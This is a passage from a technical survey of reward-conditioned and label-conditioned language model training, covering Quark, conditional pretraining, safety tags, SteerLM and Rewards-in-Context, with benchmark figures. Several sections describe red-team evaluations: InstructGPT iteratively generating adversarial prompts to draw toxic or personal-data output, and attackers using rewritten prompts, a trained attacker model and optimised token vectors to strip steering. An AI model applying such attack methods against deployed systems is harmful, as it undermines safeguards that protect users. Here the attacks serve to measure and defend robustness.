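The fairest later comparison with PPO is in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), which shares its first author with Quark. The paper trains an adapter, an additional model whose next-token probabilities multiply those of an unchanged GPT-2 large. On the toxicity task, the toxic probability was 0.031 when the adapter was trained with Quark, 0.029 with PPO and 0.032 with NLPO, another reinforcement learning method. Quark had the lowest perplexity, at 11.94 compared with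 12.47 for PPO. Quark's earlier lead in toxicity disappeared, so its simpler training is the better argument for using it.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) leaves the language model unchanged and instead uses a small reward model during generation. At each step, the reward model scores the most likely next tokens, and the method multiplies each token's probability by exp(strength × score). Users can change the strength at any time, much as they can change a reward token. Scoring the candidates means that running GPT-2 large takes 3.4 times as much computation, but it adds only about 3 per cent for a model with 65 billion parameters.

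Deng and Raffel report a toxic probability of 0.014 at a perplexity of 13.06. The toxic probability is lower than Quark's 0.035, but the two scores come from different versions of Perspective API, which Google had changed in the meantime. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.257 under the 2023 version instead of 0.520, while the figures for Quark and PPO were still those from 2022. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns against such comparisons because it found that scoring the same models at different times can change the conclusions.

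The sentiment results are easier to compare because unmodified GPT-2 had the same scores in both papers. With one setting, Deng and Raffel's method made 48.4 per cent of the continuations of negative prompts positive, slightly more than Quark's 46.6 per cent, but its perplexity was higher, at 19.23 compared with 14.54. Unlike Deng and Raffel's method, Quark had the advantage of training with the same classifier that scored the outputs in the test.

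*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, applied a simplified version of Quark to a model that follows instructions. This version discarded old texts after each round because re-sorting a growing pool took too long. It trained only on the top band because using more bands raised the reward less efficiently. These changes turn Quark into repeated filtering, which is much closer to the calculation with the three replies, and the user can no longer choose a band.

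*STEER* (2023), a method for rewriting text in another style, replaced the single reward token with three, one each for style, fluency and similarity to the original text. The three-token version reached higher rewards than the version that multiplied the three scores together.

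## 2023: good and bad labels during pretraining

Quark trains a finished language model to drop habits it picked up from its training text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked why developers first teach a model to imitate insults, private details and badly written code, and then correct it. Correction is difficult because large models tend to retain their training data, and this tendency grows with model size. Earlier studies had linked deleting bad text before training to less capable models and stronger social biases, so Korbak and colleagues kept the text and labelled it.

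### How conditional training works

Their method, conditional training, prepares the text in three steps:

1. A program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code.
2. A reward function scores each segment.
3. The program puts a "good" control token before every segment whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before the others. It leaves a random 1 per cent of segments unlabelled.

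The model trains on this text from the start. If c1 is the label of the first segment x1, and so on, the loss for a document of n segments is

−log p(c1, x1, c2, x2, …, cn, xn)

The model therefore learns to predict the labels as well as the text. To generate text, the user starts with the good token. The model might then write a bad token before its second sentence and continue with bad text, so Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tokens to zero, which leaves the first good token as the only label for the whole output. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line and deleted these tokens afterwards. Training on the unlabelled 1 per cent slightly improved the model's general ability and hardly affected the amount of bad content.

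Quark sorted whole continuations into K bands, whereas conditional training applies two labels to single sentences or lines. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling these smaller units worked substantially better. The good token also keeps the same meaning throughout training, while Quark's top token came to mean higher and higher scores. Conditional training uses existing text instead of the model's own samples, so it has no online rounds to improve the result and can at best reproduce the human text that meets the threshold.

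In this respect the method is closer to the decision transformer, a comparison Korbak and colleagues also make. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) places the method within the Bayesian view from Korbak's 2022 paper, in which alignment means conditioning a language model on evidence about what people prefer.

### Three tasks and five rivals

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They chose three tasks with automatic scorers:

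- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.
- **Personal information.** A program called Scrubadub counts names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character.
- **Code style.** A program counts violations of PEP8, the style guide for the Python programming language, per character.

The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. The table shows how each alternative objective treats bad text and how well it performed.

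| Objective | Treatment of bad text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Imitates it | Most bad content |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest | Second-best or best at reducing bad content, but the largest loss of ability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other tasks |
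| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's log probability by exp(reward / β) | Slight improvement, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting a predicted reward | Slight improvement, clear loss of ability |

The researchers measured bad content by generating 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaging the scorer's ratings. On toxicity, the average was 0.0141 for standard pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training. They measured general ability by estimating the KL divergence between each model and GPT-3, or Codex for code. Of the methods that used feedback, only conditional training was on the Pareto front of these two measures in all three tasks. Filtering produced fewer style violations in code than conditional training did, but it reduced general ability more.

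The same programs labelled the training text and graded the output, as in Quark's toxicity test, so the scores measure how well a model satisfies those programs. The divergence from GPT-3 also favours models trained in the standard way, as GPT-3 was. Other tests of ability mostly gave similar results. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 with conditional training and 72.1 with standard pretraining. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, conditional training fell further behind. With 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only method with feedback to catch up with standard pretraining.

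### Attacks with adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, search for prompts that would draw out bad content. The search began with a pool of human-written prompts. In each round, they gave InstructGPT four prompts, chosen mostly from those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones. After ten rounds, the replies' average scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times lower with conditional training than with standard pretraining, but the scores with conditional training kept rising without levelling off. Unlikelihood training was the most robust to these prompts on toxicity and the least robust on personal information.

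Results for the most effective single prompts were more mixed. On toxicity, the worst prompt produced an average score of 0.96 with the standard model and 0.16 with the conditional one. On personal information, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 on a prompt listing five e-mail addresses, while the worst prompt found for the standard model produced a score of 0.036. A single good token at the start may have little effect when the rest of the prompt is full of the content it is meant to prevent.

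### Adding the labels only in fine-tuning

To test whether labels are needed from the start, Korbak and colleagues switched standard models to labelled text after 50 or 90 per cent of the training text. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last 1.66 billion tokens and 0.0023 with labels for the last 330 million. The model with labels throughout was also harder to attack, taking ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

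Adding two new tokens to a trained model put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because it made the model temporarily worse for about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. But even that run was generous, since fine-tuning normally uses much less than a tenth of the training budget. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results with it were not competitive. They therefore showed that early labels beat late labels in a small model, but did not establish whether early labels also beat well-tuned RLHF.

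Labelling takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the reward model can be much smaller than the language model. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity even though only a fraction of its pretraining data had control tokens.

### Why keeping bad text can beat deleting it

With unlimited data, filtering and conditioning on one score have the same target distribution, but filtering wastes good text when data is limited. Suppose a document has 19 sentences with a toxicity score of 0.0002 each and one insult that scores 0.9. The average is about 0.045. Korbak and colleagues' filter removed documents with an average above 0.00078, so it would discard all 20 sentences. Conditional training would mark the insult as bad and keep the other 19 sentences as good examples.

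A filter can also let bad text through. For personal information, the filter allowed about one item per 3,500 characters, so a long document with a single phone number could stay in the data. The model would then learn to imitate the phone number along with the rest of the text.

Korbak and colleagues varied the threshold for both methods and found that changing it shifts the balance between bad content and general ability. In conditional training, a stricter threshold moves segments from the good label to the bad one. In filtering, it removes documents, so the model trains on the remaining ones more times. They chose very strict thresholds for conditional training, where one detected personal detail or style violation was enough for a bad label, as was a toxicity score above 0.00056. The filter's thresholds were looser, partly because few whole documents are free of bad content. A strict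 threshold also does less harm in conditional training, because the model can still learn grammar and facts from a harmless sentence labeled bad.

For the same reason, labelling errors may do less damage here than in filtering. When *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flipped labels at random to simulate classifier errors, filtering became substantially worse, though the paper also found ways to turn poor classifiers into good filters.

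In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of deleting unsafe text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained one model only on text rated 0. After ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on maths problems, this model complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for a model trained on all the text. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This supports keeping bad text even without labels, although the difference is only five percentage points.

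Some developers still delete unwanted text from pretraining data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text and added safety training afterwards.

### Web addresses as labels

A label can help a model learn even if it contains no judgement of quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts the domain name of the source, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. This revives CTRL's control codes with two changes: the training loss excludes the label, and the final 10 per cent of training uses documents without labels. A model trained without this last phase, called cooldown, averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without domain names, well below the 55.7 of a standard model.

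With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so the labels saved a third of the data. That saving reflects a gain of only one percentage point, and Gao and colleagues had the resources for just one run per experiment. But the labels helped at all four model sizes and on all three text collections tested.

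Users can also steer the model by writing a domain name before the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9 per cent correctly with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 per cent with no address, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely. Invented addresses that sounded suitable slightly improved the benchmark average.

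Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain name with a random string, and the gain in data efficiency stayed the same. The model seems to benefit from knowing which documents belong together, whatever the label means. The meaning does matter for steering, because a user who wants reliable facts cannot guess which random string to write. Gao and colleagues did not study how the labels interact with later safety training.

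### Harmfulness tags

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful text, but they inserted the label, a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions within each unsafe passage instead of in front of it. The tagged positions amounted to 5 per cent of the passage's length. Safe text received no tag, so the model learned to predict the tag wherever text was turning harmful.

Their Safe Beam Search uses this expectation during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies and extends the most probable ones. The safe version also checks how likely the tag is to be the next token after each candidate, discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and then picks the most probable of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.03 and 0.2, it discards the last two, even if they are the most fluent.

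In terms of Bayes' rule, Korbak and colleagues use the model's p(text | good) directly. Safe Beam Search combines the base model's p(text) with the same model's estimate of p(harmful | text), so the label is an output of the model rather than an input.

The headline fall in compliance with harmful requests, from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, combines the effects of several measures. Supplementing the safe text with harmful text rewritten in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and adding texts that explain why something is harmful lowered it to 20.0 per cent. The tag and its search method can account only for the remaining drop, from 20.0 to 8.4 per cent.

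Maini and colleagues also compared using tags in pretraining with using them only in fine-tuning. After further training on maths problems, the model with tags in pretraining complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests, and the model with tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30 per cent. The rewritten data probably explain part of the gap, because the 8 per cent figure matches the result for all measures combined and the other model had standard pretraining.

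Some members of the same group later studied when in pretraining to introduce the tags and rewritten texts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced them at the start, after 20 per cent or after 60 per cent of 600 billion tokens, with only safe text before that. A fourth model was trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, the models with later starts were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With Safe Beam Search, introducing the tags and rewritten texts at the start worked best in most tests, presumably because the model had more training in predicting the tag. But it also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, and the models with later starts were more resistant to attacks using optimised strings of characters. A later start also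 means fewer rewritten texts in total, so timing and quantity vary together, though Sam and colleagues note that more of these texts did not consistently make the models safer.

### A separate channel for the labels

All these labels are in the same text stream as the prompt, so later text can outweigh them. Developers also have to choose them before pretraining, and anyone who later wants to control something else has to repeat the pretraining. Castillo and colleagues tried to solve both problems.

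They explain the first with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without source labels. Such a model has to infer the source from the context:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

The sum runs over the two sources. Suppose "lol" has a probability of 0.0001 in Wikipedia text and 0.01 in Reddit text. If the context makes Wikipedia 90 per cent likely, the model gives "lol" a probability of about 0.001. A few chatty sentences could make Reddit 90 per cent likely and raise this to about 0.009. A model that receives the source as a separate input does not have to infer it from the context, so whoever writes the context cannot change the source in this way.

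Castillo and colleagues made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. They started from 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 model, removed those that were unclear, very rare or very common, and grouped similar ones. This left 844 units, each described in words. For every stretch of about 256 tokens, the training data list some units that are present in the text and some that are absent. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the labels describe in hindsight what the text contained. They are not rewards, and which units are desirable is decided only after training.

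This list goes into an encoder, a second transformer as large as the one that writes the text. The writing model can use the encoder's output, but the encoder receives nothing from the writing model, so text in the prompt cannot alter how the encoder represents the labels. Castillo and colleagues also spliced the training documents to make the text less predictable from what came before, which makes it harder for the model to ignore the labels the way Srivastava and colleagues' first networks ignored their commands. If the user gives no instructions, the model predicts the units for its next stretch of text and feeds them to the encoder itself.

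The user steers the model towards a concept by blending these predictions with units derived from example texts or a one-sentence description. Castillo and colleagues tested a model of about 3 billion parameters on 50 concepts, while attackers added text to the prompt to try to remove the concept from the replies. One attacker revised its text based on the results, another was a language model trained for the purpose, and a third optimised the numerical vectors that represent tokens. The table gives the share of the concept score that remained, except in the third column.

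| Method | Rewritten prompts | Concepts broken by trained attacker | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, units from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Separate channel, units from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a concept in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of units in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |
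| Qwen2.5 3B, concept in the prompt | 26% | – | About half or less |
| SmolLM3 3B, concept in the prompt | 19% | – | About half or less |

The fourth row is the most relevant comparison because that model received the same units as text in its prompt. It was less robust in every test, though it had also never seen the units during pretraining. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model in the third row followed concepts more strongly than the model with the separate channel.

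Castillo and colleagues also trained a 412-million-parameter version and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the attacks, the 412-million-parameter version had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary model reached at most 0.83 with any steering method. Differences in training data therefore can't explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the one-way channel from that of pretraining on the units.

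The protection covers attacks through ordinary text. An attacker with direct write access to the larger model's internal layers removed most of the steering. Castillo and colleagues also concede that text might influence the units the model predicts for itself, but they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals.

The larger model is weaker in general. It scored 35 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 38.6 per cent for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57 per cent for Qwen2.5, which had more than 20 times as much training. Castillo and colleagues say the model scored lower than Pythia because it was trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the text because labelling enough for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

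## 2023 and 2024: several scores written into the prompt

Quark's reward tokens and the good and bad labels of conditional training each rate a text on a single scale, but users usually want several things from a reply, and some of them conflict. Researchers working on control tasks addressed this problem in 2022 by replacing the single target return with a list of returns, one for each objective. In 2023, developers of language models began writing scores into the prompt as ordinary numbers. *Rewards-in-Context* combined the two ideas in 2024.

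### A list of returns as the command

The operator of a hydroelectric plant can produce more electricity by accepting a higher risk of floods downstream, but may not know how to weigh the two before seeing the possible trade-offs. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, therefore train one network to reach every outcome on the Pareto front. The operator then looks at the front and picks an outcome.

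The method is upside-down reinforcement learning with a longer command. The network predicts an action from the state, the horizon and a desired return for each objective. After every step, the program subtracts each objective's reward from its desired return. The network also multiplies its representation of the state by its representation of the command, as Srivastava's and Kumar's groups had done to stop their networks from ignoring the command.

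Other parts of the 2019 algorithm had to change, because lists of returns have no single order from worst to best. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept the episodes with the highest returns. Pareto Conditioned Networks measure how far each episode lies from the nearest episode on the front of the data, and discard the most distant ones. Episodes in crowded parts of the front get an extra penalty, so the data stay spread out. To explore, the algorithm picks a random episode on the front and raises one of its returns by up to one standard deviation. Changing only one return at a time keeps the command close to the training data. If the episode earned 8 and 3, and the standard deviation of the first return is 2, the next command might set a target between 8 and 10 for the first objective and keep 3 for the second.

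A user who specifies a target return for each objective can get policies that no preference weights would select. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the weights sum to one, the middle policy always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weights select the middle policy, although it is on the Pareto front, but a user can ask for it with the command (4, 4). Tossing a coin to choose between the other two would average (5, 5), which is better on both objectives, but Reymond and colleagues rule out such mixtures. A plant operator, for example, does not want a policy that might drain the reservoir, even if its average return is good.

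Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test, has a front of this shape. A submarine can collect one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones lie deeper and take more fuel to reach. In its best run, the network found all ten. The Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each setting of the weights, found only the two at the extremes.

The usual measure is hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 2) together cover an area of 3. A high hypervolume can hide large gaps in the front. In Deep Sea Treasure, the Radial Algorithm missed eight of the ten treasures, yet its hypervolume was less than 2 per cent below that of Pareto Conditioned Networks. Reymond and colleagues therefore also report the largest distance between any point on the true front and the nearest outcome the method found.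 The table gives averages over five runs. MONES, one of the methods listed, evolves a population of policies.

| Task | Largest gap: Pareto Conditioned Networks | Largest gap: MONES | Largest gap: Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Minecart: mine two ores and save fuel | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Crossroad: control traffic lights | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

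In a grid world with two to nine objectives, the largest gaps for MONES were equal to or smaller than the single network's with up to four objectives, but MONES did worse with more. The Radial Algorithm needs exponentially more policies as objectives are added, and Reymond and colleagues could not run it with more than five. Training one network on experience shared across all targets avoids this growth. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applied the same network to public health measures.

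### Weights and returns together

Pareto Conditioned Networks collect their own episodes. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead uses a fixed dataset. It extends the decision transformer and the simpler RvS network to this setting and calls the resulting family Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents. The dataset contains 1.8 million episodes from six simulated robot tasks, most of which trade speed against energy. Each episode includes the preference weights that the recorded agent was following.

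The agents receive these weights and a return-to-go for each objective. When the transformer received the weights as a separate token, its actions depended only weakly on them, so Zhu and colleagues attached the weights to every state, action and return instead. They also rescaled each return to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by its weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaled returns of 0.8 and 0.5, the network receives 0.56 and 0.15.

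When the agent acts, it needs target returns that suit the weights. Zhu and colleagues predict each return from the weights with a straight line, which they fit only to expert episodes because a line fitted to poor episodes would set the targets too low. If a user moves weight from jumping to running, the target for running rises and the target for jumping falls. Setting each target to the highest return recorded for that objective fails, because the objectives conflict and no episode in the data achieved all of those returns together.

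The table shows hypervolume in millions after training on the expert data. The first column of figures shows results for the policies that produced the data, and all the other methods received the preference weights as input.

| Task | Recorded policies | RvS version | Transformer version | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.32 | 6.41 | 6.21 | 4.88 | 5.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.73 | 5.54 | 5.63 |
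| Hopper | 20.9 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Walker | 5.21 | 5.14 | 4.89 | 3.74 | 3.21 |

A single network thus nearly matched a whole set of expert policies, which numbered from about 70 to more than 2,000 depending on the task. The simpler network did slightly better than the transformer, as it did in many of the single-return tests. Removing the weights from the input lowered the hypervolume of both versions in all six tasks.

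Coverage now depends on the weights as well as the returns. When Zhu and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah episodes whose weights clustered around the middle, hypervolume fell from about 5.7 million to 4.8 million. That was still higher than the recorded policies' 4.2 million, so the agents generalised to some weights missing from the data.

### One reward score in a prompt

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the written score to a general chatbot. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used a reward model to score about 100,000 existing replies, then rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During training, they put a marker and the score, to one decimal place, between the user's instruction and the reply. The model never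 generated new replies to learn from, so this is a single offline pass.

Quark's reward tokens were new symbols whose meaning the model had to learn from examples. A written number uses digits the model already learned in pretraining, and a user can write a number that is not in the data. Most of Hu and colleagues' replies scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but they found that asking for 5.0, a score not in their data, worked better.

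When someone asked how to improve their time management, the model responded to a target score of 5.0 with a list of practical steps. With a target of 0.0 it only asked what the person needed to do, and with −5.0 it replied with a garbled, unrelated programming exercise. The score evidently affected the content of the reply as well as its tone.

Hu and colleagues compared the method with filtering, reward-weighted regression and PPO. GPT-4 rated the replies to 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

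| Method | Average rating | Hours on an A100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning only | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

The method matched PPO with about 9 per cent of the computation, though Hu and colleagues had not optimised their PPO system for speed. Human raters also ranked the two about equally. A difference of 0.04 in GPT-4's ratings means little, particularly as GPT-4 was shown the conditioned model's answer first and was only told to ignore the order.

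The ratings measured helpfulness, relevance and detail, and the human raters ignored truthfulness. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditioned model gave a figure of 200 million and cited a report. The PPO model gave 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the first answer 9 points and the second 7 without checking either number.

Filtering did surprisingly badly, since in theory it has the same target distribution as conditioning on one score. But here the filter kept every reply with an above-average score, whereas conditioning used a target score of 5.0, which is far rarer. The comparison therefore does not show how a strict filter would have done.

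### SteerLM and its attributes

In SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, the prompt states levels for several attributes, such as quality, humour and helpfulness. *HelpSteer* (2023), which presents a dataset for the method, and *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describe how it works:

1. People rate a set of replies on each attribute, and an attribute prediction model learns to give the same ratings.
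2. This model rates the replies in other, existing datasets.
3. A language model trains on those replies with the ratings in its prompt.
4. The developer can add one round in which the language model writes new replies and trains on them.

The ratings are whole numbers on a short scale, such as 0 to 4 in the *HelpSteer* data. A short scale suits human raters and leaves many examples at each level. However, if every good reply has the top rating, the user cannot ask for a better one with a higher score.

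The method depends on the language model learning to follow the ratings, but its loss does not measure whether a new reply has the requested levels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the original method and uses a second version, SteerLM 2.0, to correct it. In SteerLM 2.0, the original model writes several replies to a prompt, and the attribute prediction model estimates each reply's probability of having the requested levels. Bayes' rule uses these estimates to give a target probability for each reply, and a KL loss trains the language model towards those targets. The result still depends on the quality of the attribute predictions.

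Other groups' tests were less favourable to the original SteerLM method. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* tested a version that moved far from the fine-tuned model it was compared with and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from Dong and colleagues' in several ways, so the result may not apply to theirs. Castillo and colleagues used SteerLM's layout, a list of labels with levels, to give the fine-tuned Pythia model its units in the prompt. This was less robust to attacks than using their separate channel.

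### How Rewards-in-Context trains a model

*Rewards-in-Context*, by Yang and colleagues, writes scores into the prompt as Hu's group did and aims to reach the whole Pareto front. Existing reward models score each reply in the training data on two or three qualities. The scores are rescaled as in Hu's work, rounded to one decimal place and written after the question, each behind its own marker. The language model then learns to predict the reply from the question and all its scores. Yang and colleagues credit this training step to the decision transformer and to Hu's group. They name three differences from SteerLM. SteerLM does not aim for the best trade-offs between the attributes. It uses only a few whole-number levels, which they suspect makes it harder for a model to generalise to higher scores. When SteerLM generates new replies, it reuses the prompts and ratings already in the data,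 whereas *Rewards-in-Context* chooses new targets near the Pareto front.

The offline stage has 20,000 training steps with 8 examples each, or 160,000 examples. Few of these lie near the Pareto front, since most replies have middling scores on both measures. The online rounds are meant to add more:

1. The program draws 20,000 questions from the training data. For each one, it sets every target score to the maximum except one, which it chooses at random.
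2. The model writes a reply to each question with these targets in the prompt.
3. The reward models score the replies, and the program replaces the targets with the scores that the replies actually earned.
4. The program rejects a reply if every one of its scores is at or below the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70 per cent of scores do not exceed.
5. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the remaining replies and on some of the original data, which have to pass the same test.

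Suppose a prompt asks for scores of 4.0 in helpfulness and −1.3 in harmlessness, but the reply gets 1.6 and −0.2. The reply enters the training data labelled with the scores it got, not the ones requested. This is the hindsight relabelling of 2017 and 2019, as Yang and colleagues note. Their targets are much more ambitious than those of Reymond's group, who raised one return by at most a standard deviation.

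If the scores follow a bell curve, the 0.7 quantile is about 0.52. Of the four replies about the wasps' nest, the rule rejects only the rambling one, which scored 0.5 and 0.4. The other three each have at least one score above 0.52. These three are exactly the Pareto front, but the rule can also keep replies outside it. For example, it would keep a reply with scores of 1.0 and 0.0, although the instructions with protective clothing score higher on both measures. With two independent rewards, the rule rejects 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of the replies, and with three it rejects only 34 per cent.

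### From preference weights to target scores

Most users can say that helpfulness matters more to them than harmlessness, but not that they want scores of 1.3 and 0.4. The program therefore turns preference weights into target scores. The simplest rule is linear:

target = lowest score + weight × (highest score − lowest score)

Yang and colleagues set the limits to the smallest and largest of 50,000 random draws from a bell curve, usually about −4 and 4. This keeps a few extreme scores in the data from distorting the range. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the linear rule gives targets of −4 + 0.7 × 8 = 1.6 and −4 + 0.3 × 8 = −1.6. With equal weights, both targets are 0.0, so a user who cares equally about both qualities would be asking for an average reply.

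To find a better rule, Yang and colleagues treat the choice of targets as an optimisation problem. Let z be the position of a target within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They maximise the weighted sum of the positions, w1 × z1 + w2 × z2, under a limit on how high both can be at once:

(z1^p + z2^p)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The number p sets the assumed shape of the Pareto front. With p = 2 the front is a quarter circle, and the solution is the point on the circle in the direction of the weights:

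z1 = w1 / √(w1² + w2²)

and likewise for z2. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the square root is 0.762, so the positions are 0.919 and 0.394. Scaling them to the range from −4 to 4 gives targets of about 3.4 and −0.8. The linear rule always picks a point on the straight line between the two extremes, well inside the circle. For any number of rewards and any finite p above 1, the solution is

z_i = w_i^(1/(p−1)) / (Σ w_j^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

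As p grows, the assumed front bulges outwards until it becomes the corner of a square, where both rewards can reach their maximum together. The exact solution for p = ∞ is then the maximum for every reward, whatever the weights, so the user's preferences would have no effect. Yang and colleagues adjust it by hand. With N rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum, and any other reward gets

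target = lowest score + N × weight × (highest score − lowest score)

For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the targets are 4.0 and −4 + 2 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.8. The main experiments use this rule because it is simple.

| Rule | Targets for weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Targets for weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.6 and −1.6 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| p = 2 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
| p = ∞, adjusted | 4.0 and 0.8 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

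The optimisation makes the rules look better founded than they are. It assumes the shape of the front instead of measuring it, and it assumes that a reply's score rises linearly with the target. Zhu's group had fitted their targets to the data to avoid requesting the maximum on every objective, but the adjusted rule requests exactly that whenever the weights are equal. It may work because a language model interprets "4.0" as "as high as possible", much as Hu's model did with 5.0.

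All three rules also treat a weight of zero oddly. In RLHF with several rewards, a reward with zero weight has no effect. Under these rules, it gets the lowest possible target, so the user is asking for a reply that does badly on it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a person wants to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank. With zero weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents the person would need. With zero weight on helpfulness, it kept asking what a fake identity was. Some of that evasiveness may come from the request for an unhelpful reply rather than the request for a harmless one.

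### Tests against reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, for two tasks. In the assistant task, the model answers questions from a collection of about 160,000 dialogues, and the rewards are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In the summary task, it summarises Reddit posts. One reward measures whether the summary is faithful to the post, and two others, trained on different data, predict which summaries people prefer.

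They compared the method with two forms of RLHF. Multi-objective RLHF adds up the rewards with the user's weights and trains a separate model with PPO for every setting of the weights. Rewarded Soups trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters, using the user's weights:

parameters = w1 × parameters of model 1 + w2 × parameters of model 2

The user can change these weights without any further training, but only the method with scores in the prompt needs just one model.

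The models replied to 2,000 test prompts at each setting of the weights, and the average scores gave one point on the front. *Rewards-in-Context* had the best front on all four pairs of rewards: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and faithfulness with each of the two preference rewards. Multi-objective RLHF came second in the assistant task, ahead of Rewarded Soups. *Rewards-in-Context* also had the most balanced scores when all three assistant rewards were weighted equally. A model trained with RLHF on one reward did well on that reward and poorly on the others.

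The large lead of *Rewards-in-Context* in the summary task likely has more to do with its starting model than with conditioning. It started from the original Llama-2 model, which wrote faithful summaries that people would not much like. Both forms of RLHF started from a version fine-tuned on preferred summaries, which made its summaries more likeable but less faithful. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method can use the scores to recover the original model's abilities, but the test does not show how RLHF would have done from the same starting point. The reward models that labelled the training data also graded the results, as in Quark's toxicity test.

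The saving in computation is easier to interpret. These figures are for the assistant task with two rewards and five settings of the weights:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| *Rewards-in-Context*, offline only | 54 |
| With one online round | 104 |
| With two online rounds | 153 |

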